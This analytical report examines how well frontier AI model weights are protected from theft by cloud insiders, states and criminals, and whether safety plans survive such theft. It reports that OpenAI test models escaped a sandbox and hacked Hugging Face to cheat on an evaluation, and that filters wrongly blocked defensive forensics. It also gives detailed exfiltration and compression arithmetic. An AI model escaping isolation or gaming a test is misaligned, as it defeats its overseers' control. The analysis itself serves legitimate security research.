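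On the last reading, Anthropic complied easily, but only because its standard left out a large group of people. Habryka estimated that group at 2,000 to 3,000, though he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. On his own reading, Anthropic still had to stop a technician who could reach the machines. His impression was that it could, but he said this wasn't his call and he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Nobody established whether the executives in Habryka's scenario had authorised access, so it remained unclear whether the standard left them out.

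Commenters in the thread didn't settle the technical question either. Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on the protections data centres would need to keep weights safe from someone with physical access, and inferred that the data centres didn't have those protections yet. Karnofsky guessed that extracting the weights would be quite difficult. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, whose design gives Amazon employees no way to access customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it.

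NCC Group's review is the closest thing to an audit produced in the dispute, but it covers only one company's servers, not Google's or Microsoft's. Habryka's point about hardware is consistent with the *CloakLM* finding about reading weights from a chip's memory, though doing that undetected in a working data centre would be harder.

In the same thread, Habryka thought it about 50 percent likely that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of the theft, and about 6 percent likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic, Max Hodak, put the chance that Microsoft had a team for attacking its own American customers at about zero, since executives would go to prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed emissions fraud even though, he thought, it had much less to gain.

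He also imagined a case in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing the weights raised the chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the share price. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the theft is profitable on average as long as exposure would lower the share price by less than 30 percent, ignoring prison sentences. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the incentive to steal grows with the value of having the leading model.

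Habryka was right that a low chance of an attempt doesn't amount to compliance, because the policy promised protection from specific types of attacker whether or not they had a motive. For a safety argument, though, the chance of an attempt matters a great deal. Karnofsky said his main concern at that level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a cloud company that stole Claude to improve its own products would be unlikely to pass it on to them. The same theft would do much more to weaken an argument that depends on Anthropic staying ahead of Google.

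Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, as GovAI describes, so compliance with the old text no longer matters much. The ambiguity still matters because Anthropic's Risk Report from that month keeps the same exclusion and definition. Readers still can't tell whether the claim that theft would be very challenging for most attackers applies to a technician at a cloud company.

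The dispute also exposes a weakness in the estimates by Ladish and Thiergart, who both spoke of the security of "labs". As Habryka points out, a developer's weights are at most as secure as the data centres that run them. A developer could reach SL3 in its own offices and network and still be at SL2 overall because one partner is less secure.

### What an audit could add

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that a real check would require an auditor to get secure access to a developer's private information, test its safety and security claims, and compare its practices with accepted standards. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk, including information security, which covers model theft.

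They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which measure how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

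A useful finding would include both a RAND security level, which measures the defence, and an AAL, which measures how rigorously that defence was checked. "SL3, at AAL-1" would mean that a developer appears to stop crime syndicates and insiders, based largely on the developer's own information. The same finding at AAL-2 would be considerably stronger evidence.

Most outside assessments in January 2026 used only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that gave private access usually did so under individual contracts, and could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor published. Theft of weights by people was outside the scope of METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report and of its February chapter on automated research. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research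 threshold, and that review could cover such theft.

Until recently an auditor would also have lacked a detailed standard. RAND's 2024 benchmarks list measures such as an insider-threat programme but don't specify everything one should contain. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, turns SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology and chosen to address 31 ways of attacking weights. The researchers think a developer could put the controls in place step by step within six to twelve months.

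An auditor could use such a list to record which controls are missing at which sites. This would be much better than a personal estimate, but it would not prove that an attack would fail, because a control can exist and work badly. The auditor would also need to hire people to attempt a theft.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds. For an audit of weight security, an obvious condition is that no new site has started to hold copies of the weights. Anthropic was bringing new sites online in 2026, so an audit from the spring might no longer have applied by the summer.

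*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have the US government define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and put independent examiners inside AI companies. It says outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong, and compares the examiners to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons makers' factories. RAND has studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get companies to follow security standards, looking for possible models for AI.

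### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy about defences is easier to justify than secrecy about most other safety tests, because the details could help a thief. Semafor's *View* discusses a US government plan to test models' hacking skills without publishing the details, and reports the complaint that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret methods. Publishing crash-test results doesn't make a car easier to crash, but a list of the data centres that lack a control would help a thief choose one. The names of the people who can copy weights, or the amount of data that can leave before an alarm goes off, would also help. Clinton's refusal to discuss partnerships may therefore have been entirely reasonable, even though Habryka had only his word to rely on.

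Developers could publish much more without helping thieves much. For example, they could state which attackers a test simulated, who ran it and when, whether it included the cloud partners, and whether anyone reached the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter one.

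An example with invented figures shows how such a check can help an outside reader. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer has reached SL3. If the developer publishes a list of sensible controls, the reader's estimate should stay close to 50 percent, because a developer with poor security could publish much the same list. Now suppose that an audit passes 90 percent of developers that have reached SL3 and 20 percent of those that haven't. If the developer passes, the reader's estimate should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent.

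Publishing even a one-line result can help a thief if the result is bad, because it identifies an easy target. A developer that learned it was at SL2 would have a good reason to withhold the result until it had fixed the problems, and a weaker reason to keep withholding it if it didn't fix them. If publication is voluntary, most published results will therefore be passes. Readers would have to treat the lack of a published result as a mild warning, without knowing whether the developer had failed an audit or never had one. A regulator that received every result could set a deadline for repairs before anyone published the failures.

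## Could a state or an insider take the weights?

A leading spy service could probably steal the weights of a frontier model if it made this a priority, and so could some of the people who work with them. The evidence is indirect, because no developer has publicly confirmed losing a closed frontier model to a state or to its own staff. It comes mainly from what spies and employees have stolen from other well-guarded companies, and from security failures at AI companies in 2026.

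### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The two leaks that RAND counts didn't involve a break-in. Meta had given its language model to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the files online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an employee of an early customer that already had a copy of the weights.

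The December statement is no longer quite accurate after a breach in October 2026. Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

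That wording leaves open whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them. "Incomplete" could mean unfinished training runs, or only some of the files. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders also reached Fireworks's development machines on 24 October through a cloud provider. Inc. Russia, whose account starts with that second breach, lists model weights without the word "incomplete". Since Fireworks works with open models, the weights were probably customised versions of files that anyone can download. Criminals have therefore gained access to AI weights by breaking in, but apparently not to those of a closed frontier model.

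Distillation is much more common than weight theft. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasts the many distillation cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported with the few known cases of stolen weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

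Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year, while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He took hardware plans rather than a model, but he used access that Google had given him.

Contractors used Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had released this model, which is strong at hacking, to only a small group of organisations. According to Anthropic, the contractors took no weights, so the company could still cut them off. Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code could help a thief build better tools around a stolen model, but it contains no part of the model.

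### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The spy's employer also has good reason to keep quiet, since the victim would otherwise fix the security flaw. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argues that most attacks by states never become public. He points to leaked records from America's National Security Agency, which list many targets missing from public breach reports.

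Suppose only one in ten such thefts became public within a few years. The chance of no public report would then be 90 percent if a theft had happened and 100 percent if it had not, so the lack of reports would be very weak evidence that no theft had happened. It is better evidence against theft by criminals, who usually have to sell, publish or demand money for what they steal.

Companies may also know of attempts they haven't made public. Around the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their weights. He had to ask by letter, which suggests that Congress has no routine source for this information. California's reporting rule wouldn't provide all of it, because the rule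 leaves out thefts that cause no death or injury.

A company's early statements about a breach don't help much either. Fireworks was already investigating a known intruder, yet it took about a month to go from reporting "no evidence" to giving a list that included weights. An investigator who doesn't know there was an intruder has far less information to start from.

States have stolen large, valuable designs from companies with strong reasons to protect them. Ladish describes how China obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion, and built a similar aircraft. The spies broke into less secure suppliers and used that access to reach other companies. AI developers also depend on suppliers, including the cloud companies that run their models. The comparison isn't perfect, because a few stolen drawings can be useful, but a small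 part of a weights file usually isn't.

A state might also choose not to try. According to Ladish, even the best agencies have to choose their targets, because a newly discovered software flaw can cost millions of dollars to replace once a victim notices and fixes it. A government that can get much of the same capability from distillation or open models has less reason to use its best tools to steal weights. Ladish still expects the top states to give leading AI companies high priority, which seems right if closed models stay well ahead of open ones.

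### The July 2026 breakout at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into other companies' systems. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer requests, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The company called the environment highly isolated. The only outside connection it permitted was to an internal server, so that the models could install software packages.

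OpenAI says the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, then moved through the research environment to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, might have the answers to the test. According to OpenAI, they broke in and found secret information they could use to cheat. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal.

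Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #78* that the models escaped, which could suggest that copies of them got out. By OpenAI's account, the models were looking for test answers and their commands reached other companies' machines, which is a failure of isolation rather than a theft of weights.

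The breakout is still evidence about weight security, because isolation is one of the main protections that are supposed to prevent weights from being taken. The models needed only one flaw in the one permitted connection to begin breaking out. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who works on security and AI, told Conger in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI did not seem to have built an adequate sandbox (a closed test environment). OpenAI found that its production system-level guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe, so its research systems lacked a protection that its public products had. It has since planned tighter network controls, regular automated testing and better monitoring for the whole research environment.

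How quickly a developer notices also matters. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity, but it publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. If OpenAI needed nearly that long to work out what had happened, a thief on the same network could have had time to copy a very large file. It isn't clear how close the models came to any weights, which may have had separate protection.

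### How long it takes to copy the weights out

A model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit a second can transfer that in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Few security teams could count on detecting and stopping a theft that quickly, so defenders try to cap how much data can leave. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model takes 100 days, or 10 days if the thief first compresses the file tenfold.

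A cap like this is hard to apply to a popular product, because the model's answers are also outgoing data. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about 30 kilobytes of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, or 300 times the 10-gigabyte cap. The cap might suit a research cluster or a small group of servers, but it would shut down the whole service.

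Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 that developers limit the data each server can send to the minimum its customers need, and compress the answers to lower that minimum. Pictures make this harder. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who gets one image a day along with text receives about 50 times as much data as a user who gets only text. They suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that send finished pictures and sound to customers, so that the data limit on the servers with the weights can stay low.

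They also calculated how compression affects a thief's chances. In their scenario, the thief has already broken into a server but can send data out only within normal customer traffic, and the theft fails if anyone notices before the copy is complete. The model is about 3.6 terabytes, the size they assume for GPT-4. The table applies their formula to two of their traffic estimates, one for text and one for text with images. They assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, and the last column uses 1 percent instead.

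| Data the thief can get out per day | Compression | Days needed | Chance of success, 0.1% daily detection | Chance of success, 1% daily detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 gigabytes (text) | None | 6,000 | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 0.6 gigabytes (text) | 32-fold | 188 | 83% | 15% |
| 31 gigabytes (text and images) | None | 118 | 89% | 31% |
| 31 gigabytes (text and images) | 32-fold | 3.7 | 99.6% | 96% |

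Compression matters most where the cap is tight. In the text case, it turns a hopeless sixteen-year theft into one that would probably succeed within about six months. Better monitoring helps a lot against the six-month theft but hardly at all against one that takes four days, so a developer needs both the cap and the monitoring.

The detection rates are guesses, and Brown and colleagues call theirs highly dependent on the situation. Their formula also uses the same daily chance of detection no matter how much data the thief moves. A thief who sends 31 gigabytes a day is probably easier to spot than one who sends 0.6, so the bottom two rows may be too pessimistic about the defender's chances.

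### How small a useful copy can be

When developers compress a model for everyday use, they need it to run fast and work straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training, which allows much stronger compression. Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models and tested the repaired copies on MMLU, a multi-subject, multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

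| Model | Bits kept per weight (originally 16) | Compression | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost 1.6 points at 14-fold compression, a ratio the paper rounds up to 16. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the team repaired the smaller model with 1 billion tokens of training and the larger one with 50 million. A thief with a large budget could do more repair training than the team did on either model.

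The paper also suggests that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, without full tests of whether the compressed model still works. It merits further investigation, but safety arguments shouldn't use it yet.

These results make the tenfold compression in the earlier arithmetic look optimistic. A file with one byte per weight is half the size of the 16-bit original, and shrinking it tenfold leaves 0.8 bits per weight. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still performed fairly well with slightly more than that, but the 7-billion-parameter model was badly damaged with almost twice as much. An exam score is also weak evidence of whether a copy could still carry out a long hacking operation. Still, a developer that bases its cap on the full size of the file clearly overestimates how much data a thief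 would need to take, and RAND's advice to assume a tenfold smaller file seems a sensible margin.

### Defences against copying

Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights. Further training can make a model harder to compress, but the benefit was only 3 to 10 percent, so a theft that would have taken ten days would take eleven at most.

A developer can also keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. The team found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but that recovering the whole model was much harder. The method might therefore slow down a real thief, but the experiments don't establish by how much.

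They were most optimistic about forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that record when and where the developer made a copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second. The mark was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is far less than the billion tokens used to repair the smaller compressed model, and the team didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

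If stolen weights turn up online, a watermark could help the developer prove the theft and find the site that lost them, but it doesn't prevent the theft or disable the copy. Mistral's chief executive said the copy of its model that leaked in 2024 was watermarked. A watermark wouldn't help against the thief that is hardest to stop, a spy service that keeps the model on its own servers, because the developer would never get to inspect the weights.

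Limits on outgoing data were not part of these three experiments, but the paper calls them one of the most straightforward and effective defences. The calculations above support this if the attacker has to use the network.

### Insiders

An insider may be able to steal the weights without using the network. Brown and colleagues leave out anyone who could carry the weights away on a drive, but a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 terabyte. Defenders therefore have to control who can reach the weights and what those people can bring into the building.

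The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people can access the weights. That number could be as low as 20, the limit in RAND's SL3 benchmark on people allowed to make copies, or in the thousands if Habryka's disputed estimate for cloud staff is right.

Suppose, for illustration, that a spy service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting any given person in a year. With 20 people, it has about a 2 percent chance of recruiting at least one. With 2,000 people, the chance is about 86 percent. If two people must approve every copy, the service needs two recruits, and its chances fall to about 0.02 percent for the small group and 59 percent for the large one. Requiring a second approval therefore gives strong protection in a small team, but much weaker protection in a large one where any two people can approve a copy. A real service would choose its targets carefully, and a first recruit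 could help it find a second.

Recruiters can use money, ideology or threats. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. The government collects these details to identify people who might be open to blackmail, and a foreign service can use them for the same purpose. An employee who gives in to a threat may have been loyal when hired, so background checks can't catch everyone.

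Outsiders can also gain an insider's access by taking over an account. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip maker Nvidia. According to Ladish, the group got in by tricking people and then moved through the network, without using any previously unknown software flaws. Lapsus$ wasn't a state, and Ladish says it would be only a slight exaggeration to call it a group of teenagers.

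The Fireworks breach had similar effects on its customers. According to David, someone used the company's valid credentials to read Uber drivers' licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker used the key to get data containing other credentials, and eventually placed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension stayed there for about 11 hours.

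These cases make it harder to defend a security standard that covers criminal gangs but leaves out many insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 does. A gang that takes over an engineer's account has the engineer's access and is hard to distinguish from the engineer. Hardware keys make the takeover harder, but once it has happened, the gang faces only the controls that apply to the engineer, such as a second approval or a block on reading the weights directly. If those controls can't stop a dishonest engineer, they probably can't stop the gang either.

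### How stronger AI changes attack and defence

AI can now do some of the skilled work that separates RAND's stronger classes of attacker from the weaker ones. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught a tool on a decoy server that takes over other people's AI models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the tool has these models search for targets and break in, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It steals the use of a model, not the weights, and was partly intended to mine cryptocurrency. Symantec's researchers thought none of the techniques were new, but that combining them lowered the skill an attacker needs.

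The models in OpenAI's July test were much more capable, since they found and used previously unknown flaws at two companies. If ten criminals with such a model can do the work of a hundred specialists, a gang in RAND's OC3 class could attempt something closer to an OC4 operation. A developer at SL3 would then be less secure, even if its defences hadn't changed. The gang would still lack a state's wiretaps, recruited employees and access to suppliers, so AI probably narrows the gap more for hacking than for other ways of stealing weights.

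Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July attack largely with AI, and Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first so they could prepare their defences, as Conger reports. A frontier developer has an unusual advantage because it can use its best model to search its own code for vulnerabilities before anyone outside has access to that model.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack, the filters on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. An attacker using a stolen model, or one stripped of its safeguards, wouldn't have faced that delay.

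A developer also has to fix the flaws its models find, both in its own systems and in its partners' systems, while an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Defences that work even when the software has flaws should therefore stay effective longer than those that depend on finding every flaw first. If hardware limits how fast data can leave, an attacker with a new flaw every day would still have to get a terabyte through a slow connection. If software enforces the limit, the attacker could use the next flaw to remove it.

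## Do plans that rest on a lead or on restricted release survive theft?

Some safety plans depend on time. A careful developer might use a lead over its rivals for safety research, or it might give a dangerous capability only to trusted users while everyone else prepares. A rival state that steals the weights can shorten that time. How much it gains depends on whether it has enough chips, how soon it would have had a similar model anyway, and whether the stolen model can speed up AI research.

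### Getting ahead in order to be careful

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, described such a plan in *The Checklist* (2024). He presented it as his own view, not a company commitment. It has three periods:

1. Before AI can replace human researchers, the developer stays close to the frontier, because it needs access to the most capable models to do useful safety work. Bowman calls this perhaps the top priority of the period, subject to strict safety limits.
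2. Once AI can do that research, the developer uses it to make much faster progress on safety.
3. When models become broadly superhuman, the developer relies on the safeguards that came out of the second period. Bowman thinks that adequate safeguards will probably exist only because of that work, and that a developer is unlikely to recover from major errors made this late.

The developer doesn't have to be first, but the second period has to last long enough to produce the safeguards. Bowman warns that this period could end abruptly if AI starts improving AI very quickly. Theft could also shorten it, because a rival with the same research tool would pressure the developer to move faster.

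Bowman wants to secure the weights mainly so that thieves can't disable the safeguards. He wants to protect research secrets for a different reason, to keep the developer at or near the front. But the weights of a model that can do research would also help a rival catch up, so developers whose plans depend on a lead have a second reason to protect the weights.

### Is SL4 enough for a model that speeds up research?

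For the second period, Bowman proposes security against "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks", which is roughly RAND's SL4. He says this is about the most Anthropic could do without heavily interfering with its own research.

Critics who replied to Bowman thought this was too little security for that period. Bowman himself expected that AI would already be speeding up research very significantly and that the weights would become one of the most sought-after resources in history. Leading states would therefore probably make stealing them a top priority, and SL4 is not meant to stop attacks of that kind. The critics wanted SL5 by the time AI made researchers about five times as productive, and something stronger soon afterwards. They accepted that SL5 would be very expensive and that complete isolation would prevent a developer from serving the public. A developer in a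 race may therefore be unwilling to adopt the security the plan needs.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, argues that if rivals can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't put safety first without falling behind. He has in mind a model as useful as making all of a company's employees ten times faster, which he estimates would only triple the company's overall progress because computing power matters more than labour.

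Suppose a developer that wants to slow down builds such a model when it is six months ahead of its rival. It could move at three times the normal pace, but it chooses to spend a year at the normal pace and use the extra capacity for safety. This example is simplified, and all its figures except the tripling are invented.

| What the rival has | Position at the start | Rival's pace | Position after a year |
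|---|---|---|---|
| No stolen model | 6 months behind | Normal | 6 months behind |
| A stolen model that doesn't speed up research | Level | Normal | Level |
| The stolen research model and few chips | Level | 1.5 times normal | 6 months ahead |
| The stolen research model and plenty of chips | Level | 3 times normal | 24 months ahead |

If there is no theft, the developer can spend the whole year on safety work. If the rival steals the research model but has few chips, the developer could stay level by moving at 1.5 times the normal pace, which would still leave half of its capacity for safety. If the rival has plenty of chips, the developer has to either fall behind or give up the safety work.

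The table assumes that theft closes the whole gap at once, which is too pessimistic. The thief would need time to get the model running and wouldn't have all the know-how behind it. But a model that can do AI research could help the thief recover some of that know-how. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that stolen models could improve themselves or other systems without human help, so a single theft might keep a rival competitive for a long time.

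In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, China steals an American company's research model early in 2027. Later that year, the company finds signs that a newer model is working against it, but slowing down is a hard choice because China is only months behind. The scenario illustrates how theft could discourage caution, but it isn't evidence that events would happen this way.

### Amodei's extra year or two

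Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a plan that needs more time than the current lead provides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that developers should improve their models more slowly. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended).

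His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Weight security is not one of these steps, and Anthropic committed to the first immediately without making it depend on better security.

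The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does support stronger protection against model theft, along with limits on chip sales to China and action against distillation, so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. He seems to treat weight security as one of several ways to preserve the lead, rather than a condition developers must meet before slowing down.

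His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, none specifically about weight security. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and the overall pace of development. An audit could include weight security, and a good law would probably require it to, because a speed limit on an American developer doesn't apply to a foreign government that has stolen its model.

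The plan would be difficult even without theft. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. If American companies alone stopped improving their models for a year, China would probably catch up about halfway through. Amodei is asking for a slower pace rather than a halt, so the lead would last longer, but gaining a full year or two would still require China to slow down too or fall further behind. Better weight security helps by preventing China from catching up through theft.

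The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article discusses a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. One input to the model is the capability gap, which a successful theft would shrink almost immediately. According to the article, the laggard in this model stops sprinting when it becomes more worried about a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, weight security can protect the leader's head start for a while, but it doesn't give the laggard a reason to stop trying to steal the weights.

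### Giving a dangerous capability only to vetted users

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had an equally strong tool. OpenAI similarly limits the full cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions work on a developer's own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Attackers used its less capable models instead. They included a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote it until it evaded detection. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but it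 couldn't have cut the group off from a stolen copy of the model.

An attacker can also get access by stealing a customer's credentials. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key stolen from a vetted user would give an attacker access to a restricted model until the developer cancelled the key.

The talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* compares the developer's service to a front door and theft of the weights to a back door. The back door is a bigger problem for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. Restrictions on biological help mainly exclude novices and small groups, most of whom couldn't break into a frontier developer, whereas restrictions on cyber capabilities are meant to exclude hackers, including the state agencies and criminal gangs most able to steal weights. If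 one of those agencies or gangs steals the model, the restriction can still keep it from ordinary criminals, but it has failed to exclude one of the most dangerous groups it was meant to stop.

Limiting the number of Mythos 5 customers doesn't limit the number of places someone could steal the model from, because every server that runs the public Fable 5 holds the same weights.

Theft also shortens the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose defenders with early access fix 15 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month. If attackers get an equally good model after six and a half months, about 35 percent of the flaws remain. If a thief gets the model after one month, 85 percent remain. Restricted release helps defenders in both cases, but much less in the second.

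### How much can a thief do without enough chips?

Weights are useless without chips to run them on, and China is short of chips. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will supply 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that, of the factors under American control that could let China close the gap, access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant.

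Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has described the same shortage. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, he said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that he expected Huawei's shortage to last at least three years.

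However, Liang was talking about the chips needed to train a model, and a thief doesn't have to train one. If one copy of a stolen model needed, say, 64 chips to run, 16,000 chips could run 250 copies. Each copy could work on many tasks at once, so 250 would be more than enough for a large hacking campaign. The chip shortage is therefore a weak defence against misuse by a state, but a better one against a small group that can't buy or rent a few dozen advanced chips without attracting attention.

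The Chinese government may also be less short of chips than DeepSeek is. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026 for all of China's AI companies, so the government could give a single project the 200,000 that Liang wanted if it cared enough. Chinese companies also have other sources of chips. Michael Kratsios, a senior American official, said that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 was almost certainly trained on advanced Nvidia chips that the company had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

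Chips matter much more in a race between states, especially once models speed up research, because a state then needs to run many copies of the model and carry out large experiments. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" later in 2026 using about eight times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as DeepSeek has in total. A thief with OpenAI's model but only DeepSeek's chips would get much less research out of it than OpenAI would. Transformer suggests that a temporary lead in chips could become permanent if AI starts improving itself.

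But a developer gets that growing lead only if it uses its chips to move ahead. If it uses most of them for safety research, or leaves some idle, the thief needs fewer chips to catch up. An advantage in chips therefore lets a developer slow down somewhat after a theft, but less than it could have if the model had stayed secret.

### What if similar models arrive within months anyway?

Stealing a model may not save the thief much time. China's best models were about six and a half months behind, and most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours also says that China was expected to match Mythos within months. So even if nobody steals a restricted model, the restriction may serve little purpose after about half a year, and a safety argument that relies on it should include an expiry date.

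This is a strong reply when the concern is misuse. Theft would bring forward a danger that was coming anyway, and the added harm would depend on what defenders could have done in the lost months. They could have fixed a lot of software to guard against cyberattacks. Six months is probably too short to build many new defences against biological weapons, so a theft at the start of that period might not change the outcome much for those weapons.

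This reply is much weaker in a race between states, because the people who worry about the race think months matter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

A lag of a few months could also matter more if AI speeds up research. At three times the normal pace, a developer makes eighteen months of ordinary progress in six months. A rival six calendar months behind would then be missing much more capability, and would gain much more by stealing the newest model.

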